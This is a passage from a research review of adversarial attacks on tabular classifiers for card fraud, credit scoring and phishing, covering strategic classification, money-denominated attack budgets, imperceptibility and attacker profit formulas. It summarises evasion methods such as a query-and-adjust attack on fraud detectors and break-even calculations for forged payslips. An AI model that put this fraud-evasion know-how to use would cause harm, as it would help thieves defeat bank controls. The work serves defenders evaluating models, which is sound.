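The experiments also treat the changeable features as independent. This counts the cost of changing linked columns, such as the applicant's addresses, twice and allows impossible combinations of values. Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid such combinations by using a program to extract rules from the data. In their phishing example, a page whose links are all empty can't have 20 percent of its links pointing to other sites. Their attack first looks for a low-cost change that fools the model, then adjusts the record to satisfy the rules.

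### When honest people respond to the classifier too

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related problem called strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant, who knows how it works, can change his record at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes his record only if doing so gets him accepted and costs less than 2.

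In the terms used above, Contestant has a gain of 2 and will accept almost any profit. Everyone has the same gain and therefore the same budget. Kireev and colleagues let the gain vary, and found only one earlier study in this field that did so, by Sundaram and colleagues.

Contestant need not be a criminal. Hardt and colleagues describe a school that admits children partly on the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts academic success. Parents who hear about this can fill an attic with unread books to improve their child's chance of admission.

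The school can still use the number of books. Suppose it wants to admit children with more than 100 books at home, and each extra book costs a family 0.05 on a scale where admission is worth 2. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get in, but not 40. If the school sets the bar at 140, every family with more than 100 books will reach it, and no other family will. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but families that start with 101 to 139 books have to buy books they don't need.

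This method works for separable costs, which have the form

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\ c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

The cost of moving from $x$ to $y$ depends on a value for each record, such as what the books are worth, and moving to a record with a lower value is free. Hardt and colleagues prove that with such costs, Jury, the player who chooses the classifier, can efficiently learn a nearly optimal one.

For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, roughly classifiers that no small adjustment would improve. If a similar conjecture holds, no efficient method can always find one of those either.

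A bank could apply the school's solution by requiring a higher stated income, whereas Kireev's training makes the model rely less on income. The higher requirement preserves the information in stated income only if nearly everyone exaggerates to the same extent. If some applicants refuse to lie, it excludes honest people who would have qualified under the old requirement.

Hardt and colleagues also tested a defender who gets the costs wrong, which Kireev's experiments don't cover. They used 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. Most of the costs represent lost revenue, since a spammer who deletes a link to evade the filter also loses the clicks. In Kireev's terms, deleting the link reduces the gain, so the gain isn't constant. The researchers trained their classifier on one cost function, then let spammers respond according to another, with different weights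 and an extra term for the distance moved. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even with a small amount of gaming. However, both classifiers were linear, and the test used only 15 of the 60 features.

Another way to use incentives is to ask which mistakes would benefit an attacker. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) studies this with images. A model trained to resist every possible mistake classified 79.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1 percent for an ordinary model. Part of that loss is unnecessary if the attacker benefits only from certain mistakes. The approach is less useful in fraud detection, where there are only two classes and the attacker obviously wants a fraudulent payment to pass as legitimate.

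### Later work on money budgets

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) gives each change of category its own price. A Yahoo address costs 12 cents from an online shop, an EarthLink address costs $50 because the buyer has to subscribe to an internet provider, and some addresses are no longer available. A false income now costs about $10, the price of a fake payslip, instead of $1 for every extra dollar. The cost of Change A therefore falls from $10,000 to about $10.

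They also tighten the simplified version of the attack used in training. The attacker can still mix categories, but the entries for each category must be non-negative and add up to 1. The resulting models were more accurate than those from the earlier method, both with and without an attack, in every setting they tested.

The same paper adapts the defence to decision trees. A neural network first learns a numerical code for each category while under attack, then a program merges categories with very similar codes, and an ordinary tree model trains on the result. The tree can't distinguish between merged categories, so an attacker gains nothing by swapping one for another. For LightGBM, a popular tree model, accuracy was:

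| Data and attacker's budget | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, $10 | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Credit applications, $1 | 74.1% | 49.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | 83.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% | 72.5% |

The first result is impressive because the defence removes nearly all of the damage and lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. But the budgets exclude some important attacks. An attacker with $10 can't buy a $20 card, and one with $1 can't buy a $10 payslip, so the second row doesn't test false incomes. In this paper too, Kireev and colleagues leave open what happens if the assumed prices are wrong.

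In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) measure cost in effort instead of dollars. A change that a phisher can make within a day counts as one unit, and a change that takes weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, counts as four. They computed the exact minimum cost of evasion for 300 phishing pages against four types of model. The median was 2 for every model, even though all four had performed almost perfectly on unaltered pages. With all features available, more than 80 percent of the lowest-cost successful attacks relied on three features that are easy to change.

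They conclude that a defender has to change the features or their costs, because no choice of model can raise the cost of evasion above a certain floor. The proof doesn't establish this for every model, because it assumes that a given share of pages can get past each model with one cheap change, and that share depends on the model. A model that ignored the cheap features would have no such pages. The four models tested were trained in the ordinary way, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training would have raised the median.

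*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) applies the idea of profit beyond single records. It models a money launderer who watches which accounts the authorities freeze, infers the detection threshold, and then splits transfers, changes their timing or opens new accounts. At each step, the launderer weighs the value of the laundered funds against the cost of departing from the current pattern. The launderer's costs therefore depend on the defender's last action, whereas Kireev's price list is fixed.

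Most researchers still don't set attack budgets in money. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a borrower can alter a self-reported income but not a date of birth, yet gives its attacker a uniform $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05. *TabAttackBench* chooses budgets between 0.01 and 1 according to how well each attack succeeds. Ben-Tov and colleagues agree that attackers care about money but object that someone has to set prices by hand for every new kind of data. Their automatic measure avoids that work but can't show whether an attack would make a profit.

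## Does imperceptibility matter when nobody reads the input?

The basic utility formula has no term for getting caught. Many researchers would call this a serious omission, because they think an attack that people notice has failed. Others reply that no person looks at most card payments, so a thief doesn't need to hide the changes from people. Both sides have good arguments, but they tend to be thinking of different systems.

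### The case for going unnoticed

In the example that Ballet and colleagues use, the model only advises the bank on whether to grant the loan, and an expert may then read the application. If the applicant has fooled the model with a form that makes no sense, the expert can overrule the advice. At a bank that works this way, the application has to stay credible.

This gives less support than it seems to for LowProFool, their attack that avoids changing the fields an expert would check. They want the altered application to look credible "in coherence with the model's prediction", so the expert has to find both the application and the model's decision reasonable. Suppose someone who earns $20,000 a year asks for a $100,000 loan and gets the model to approve it by misreporting how many pets she has. The loan officer will find nothing wrong with the stated income, which is true, but will wonder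 why the model approved the loan. The officer can then refuse it without finding the lie. A convincing false payslip avoids this problem because it makes the approval look reasonable to the officer as well as fooling the model.

He et al. treat imperceptibility as something people expect of any adversarial example, and borrow the phrase "indistinguishable to the human eye" from Goodfellow's work on images. Convention alone is a weak argument, because thieves don't have to follow it. Their better argument is that a record is easier to detect if it departs from the usual statistics of the data. A bank can run an outlier check on every payment, so a thief may have to make a payment look statistically typical even when no employee will read it.

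Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, study attacks on software, where the attacker has to alter a working program and not just the list of features that a detector extracts from it. They want anyone who designs such an attack to state four things:

- which changes the attacker can make;
- what the program must still do afterwards, such as steal data;
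- how the program will look realistic to someone who inspects it;
- which automatic processing the change has to survive, such as a tool that deletes code that never runs.

They call the third condition plausibility. If $z$ is the original program, $T(z)$ is the altered one, and $\Pi$ is a set of tests that people usually perform by hand, the condition is

$$\pi(T(z)) = 1 \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,$$

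where 1 means that the program passes. Pierazzi and colleagues consider this critical "in many scenarios", which is not the same as all of them. If nobody inspects the input, $\Pi$ contains no tests and everything passes. Their framework can therefore describe an unread card payment as well as a loan file. Automatic processing still matters in both cases, because a payment that nobody reads has to get past the bank's validity rules.

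### The case against requiring it

Kireev and colleagues doubt that imperceptibility has a clear meaning for tabular data. They also object that requiring it discourages people from studying effective but conspicuous changes.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask what real attackers are free to do. They looked for a product, service or system that someone could attack only by making the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and didn't find a compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and viewers tolerate the visible changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

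They sort attackers by what they can submit. Their own examples mostly involve pictures, sound and software, but the categories can also be applied to tables:

| What the attacker can submit | Example with a table |
|---|---|
| A given record with a change that nobody can detect | None obvious |
| A given record with any change that preserves its content | A transfer that must still move the same sum to the same account |
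| Any record that looks real to a person | A loan application that an officer will read |
| Any record that does a particular job | A payment with a stolen card |
| Any record at all | Invented records that someone submits to learn how a model responds |

The top row is hard to fill because tabular data contains exact values, so anyone who can compare the two records will find even a one-dollar change. A loan officer usually sees only the altered record, so Ballet's example supports requiring the application to look real, but not requiring it to stay close to the honest version.

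Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers often benefit from stealth. A subtle attack is easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. They object only to assuming that every attacker needs stealth. They also describe their examples as sketches, so their failure to find a compelling case does not prove that none exists.

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, make the argument for stolen cards. They say that imperceptibility should not be one of a fraudster's goals, because people look at only a few suspicious payments. Their attack divides a payment into

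$$x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle.$$

The thief controls $x_c$, such as the amount, and knows $x_k$, such as the card number, but can't see $x_u$, such as the history of earlier payments. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Look at the known features of the next payment.
2. Draw the controllable features at random from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the known ones.
3. Submit the payment, and score 1 if the bank accepts it or 0 if the bank blocks it.
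4. Adjust the distribution to make high-scoring choices more likely.

The thief aims to get as many payments accepted as possible in a limited number of attempts. The attack doesn't measure a perturbation because the thief makes up each payment, so there is no original to stay close to. Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets against two fraud detection systems and report that it was effective.

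They also point out that attacks designed to be imperceptible are very inefficient when nobody reads the input. The Boundary attack, for example, starts from a record that already fools the model, then queries the model repeatedly while moving that record closer to the original. A fraudster could simply submit the first record, so researchers who count the later queries will make fraud look harder than it is.

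### How often do researchers consider it?

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* covers 53 papers that propose attacks on tables. The reviewers recorded which practical conditions each paper built into its attack or tested:

| Condition | Papers out of 53 |
|---|---|
| The attack fools the model | 53 |
| The altered records are valid | 44 |
| The datasets suit the purpose | 30 |
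| The attack faces at least one defence | 19 |
| The attack is efficient | 18 |
| The altered records also fool other models | 15 |
| The altered records look plausible | 11 |
| The correct class stays the same | 6 |

Two of the 11 papers set a low standard for plausibility. They only round values that must be whole numbers and keep each value between a minimum and a maximum.

The reviewers worry that simple validation or manual review would catch many of the altered records. But a paper may have a good reason to leave plausibility out. Five papers mention plausibility and question whether it should apply strictly. Gressel and colleagues, for instance, argue that people should judge the finished phishing page, not the features that a program extracts from it. The other 37 papers don't discuss plausibility.

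Many of those 37 still use the $L_p$ norm, which image researchers adopted to keep changes invisible. In total, 34 papers build an $L_p$ norm into the goal of the attack and only 16 discuss plausibility, so at least 18 use a norm without discussing whether the result would look plausible.

### Who sees a payment that the model accepts?

If analysts read only the payments that a model flags, they never read a successful evasion, because the attack works by getting the payment's score below the threshold for flagging.

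A limited search found no published figure for the share of payments or loan applications that people review. The Feedzai study of online card payments allows a rough estimate for one detector. Out of every 100,000 payments, the detector would flag about 700 of the 1,200 fraudulent ones and 990 legitimate ones. Analysts who read every flagged payment would see only 1.7 percent of all payments and would miss about 500 frauds, even with no attack on the model.

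An attack can make a detector miss many more frauds. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) considers attackers who work from a substitute model. In tests on two sets of real bank data, the attacks evaded detection 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the detector. Analysts who relied on those detectors to choose their cases would not have seen most of the attacks.

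But many systems have more than two outcomes. Suppose a bank blocks payments with a fraud score above 0.9, sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to an analyst, and accepts the rest. A thief who lowers a payment's score from 0.95 to 0.70 avoids the automatic block, but an analyst will read the payment. In this system, imperceptibility matters most when an attack lowers the score enough to avoid the block but not enough to avoid review.

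In the Sony team's test on a commercial fraud detector, most of the altered transactions got a lower risk score, but few escaped human review. The team say in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that fraud detection systems often include one or more layers of human review, because a model can miss fraud and block honest sales. This is compatible with Lunghi's view that people see few payments, since those few may include many of the partly successful attacks.

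People are more likely to read loan applications than card payments, and European law may widen the gap. The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. From December 2027, high-risk systems must allow for human oversight, including the ability to overrule the system. The Act doesn't require someone to read every application, so a lender could give an employee the power to overrule the model and still approve most applications without anyone reading them.

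### Reviews that come later

A person may also look at a record after the bank has accepted it. A cardholder may dispute a payment she doesn't recognise, which can lead the bank to return her money (a chargeback). An auditor may check a random sample of loans, or a borrower may stop paying.

The cardholder is an important observer, but she doesn't see the features that the thief altered. Her statement shows the amount and the shop's name, not the device type or email domain. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone makes the payment no easier or harder for her to notice. Hiding a change is therefore different from hiding a fraud, and the distance between two records doesn't measure how well a thief has hidden the fraud.

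If a borrower defaults, an investigator may open her file and check her salary with her employer, but if she repays the loan on time, the bank may never have a reason to look at the file.

With random audits, it matters how often the attacker strikes. Suppose a bank audits 1 percent of the records it accepts, chosen at random. The table shows an attacker's chance of escaping every audit if auditors recognise half of the altered records they see, or 90 percent of them:

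| Number of attacks | Auditors recognise half | Auditors recognise 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 40.5% |
| 500 | 8.2% | 1.1% |

Someone who lies on a single application gains almost nothing from a subtler lie, but a gang that submits 100 applications has a much better chance of success if its forgeries are hard to recognise.

Detection can also make later attacks less likely to work. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender can collect examples of an attack and train a better model on them. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a fraudster who uses many stolen cards to learn which payments a model accepts, while the bank blocks some of the cards. Banks also have to keep updating their models because customers' habits change, so a trick may stop working even if the bank never notices it. In this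 setting, stealth gives the fraudster more time to use what they have learned.

Lunghi and colleagues, in *FRAUD-RLA*, cite earlier research suggesting that most fraudsters don't adapt their first payment with a stolen card to the owner's habits. Some more elaborate attacks use malware on the victim's device to study past payments and then imitate them. They do this to get past a model that knows the customer's habits, and they would need to do so even if the bank had no analysts.

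### Does the correct answer have to stay the same?

Image researchers want an attack to leave the correct answer unchanged, while Kireev and colleagues consider this requirement counterproductive for tables.

For stolen cards, the requirement makes no difference. A payment is fraudulent because the cardholder didn't authorise it, so the correct label is still "fraud" however many changes the thief makes to the device, the email domain or the time.

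Credit models predict something that hasn't happened yet, namely whether the borrower will repay. Some ways of changing a record affect that outcome and others don't:

| What the person does | Is the record true? | Does the outcome change? | Has the model been fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes down $10,000 of income that she doesn't earn | No | No | Yes |
| Earns $10,000 more | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
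| Pays to share a line of credit with someone who has a good score | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Uses a different phone to pay with a stolen card | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two rows show that an attacker can fool a model with a record that contains no false statements, so checking every field against documents would not stop either attack. The important question is whether the person's action changes the actual outcome that the model is meant to predict.

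If a bank counts every possible change as an attack, it treats the first two rows alike. Training the model to resist a $10,000 change in income teaches it to ignore some of the difference between applicants who report incomes of $50,000 and $60,000. This helps if the extra income is usually false, but makes the model worse if it is usually real. Kireev's argument is therefore more convincing for card fraud than for credit. A lender who follows it needs to know how many applicants lie about their income, or get income figures from a source applicants can't alter.

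For malware, the requirement usually matches what the attacker wants. A program that no longer steals data may get past a detector, but it is useless to its author. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore test whether the altered program still does what the original did. Similarly, a thief's altered payment still has to be worth making. She could probably get a payment of one cent accepted, but she would gain almost nothing from it.

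### The price of getting caught

Cost and imperceptibility partly overlap, because an attacker who gets caught takes a loss. Kireev and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate the chance of detection from public statistics and subtract the expected loss from the gain.

Let $p$ be the chance that someone detects the fraud in time to take back the whole gain $g$. If the attack costs $c$ and there is no further penalty, it pays on average when

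$$(1-p)\,g - c > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{g}.$$

For a payment of $267 and a cost of $20.20, the thief breaks even if the bank recovers the money $1 - 20.20/267$, or 92.4 percent, of the time. The thief therefore still profits on average if the bank recovers it nine times out of ten.

A penalty $F$ changes this considerably. The thief now loses both the gain and $F$ whenever someone detects the fraud, so the attack pays only if

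$$p < \frac{g-c}{g+F}.$$

With the same cost of $20.20, the highest chance of detection at which the attack still pays is:

| Payment | No penalty | Penalty worth $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 66.3% | 3.8% |
| $267 | 92.4% | 19.5% |
| $2,000 | 99.0% | 66.0% |

These figures assume that the fraud is detected early enough to recover the money. A chargeback often comes after the thief has received the goods, so the bank or the shop bears the loss and the thief keeps the gain. The attack is then profitable if $g - c - pF > 0$. With no penalty, the thief makes $246.80 on the $267 payment even if the cardholder is certain to complain.

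A loan applicant who gives her real name and address has much more to lose. Suppose a $10 forged payslip would save her $2,000 on a loan. If the bank finds out, she loses the saving and faces consequences she would pay $20,000 to avoid. The forgery is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below $1{,}990/22{,}000$, or about 9 percent.

The same reasoning gives imperceptibility a value in dollars. If a less visible change lowers the chance of detection from $p_1$ to $p_2$, it is worth

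$$(p_1 - p_2)(g + F)$$

to the attacker. Lowering the chance from 10 to 5 percent is worth $1,100 to the loan applicant. To the thief with the $267 payment and no penalty, it is worth at most $13.35, which is less than the price of a new card. Ballet's applicant therefore has good reason to worry about what an expert will notice, while Kireev's thief can mostly ignore it.

If a bank ignores the chance of detection when it tests its model, it will overestimate how worthwhile some attacks are. It may then give up some accuracy to stop attacks that nobody would risk, but it won't overlook the attacks that people do make. If it tests only imperceptible changes, it can overlook the conspicuous ones that thieves use. When the bank doesn't know who will read a record, it is safer to leave imperceptibility out of the test.

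To include detection properly, the bank has to estimate $p$, but its files show only the fraud that someone found. This is less of a problem for stolen cards, because many cardholders complain about payments they didn't make. But when a borrower lies about her income and repays on time, nobody has a reason to investigate. To find out how common such lies are, the bank also has to audit loans that seem to be going well.
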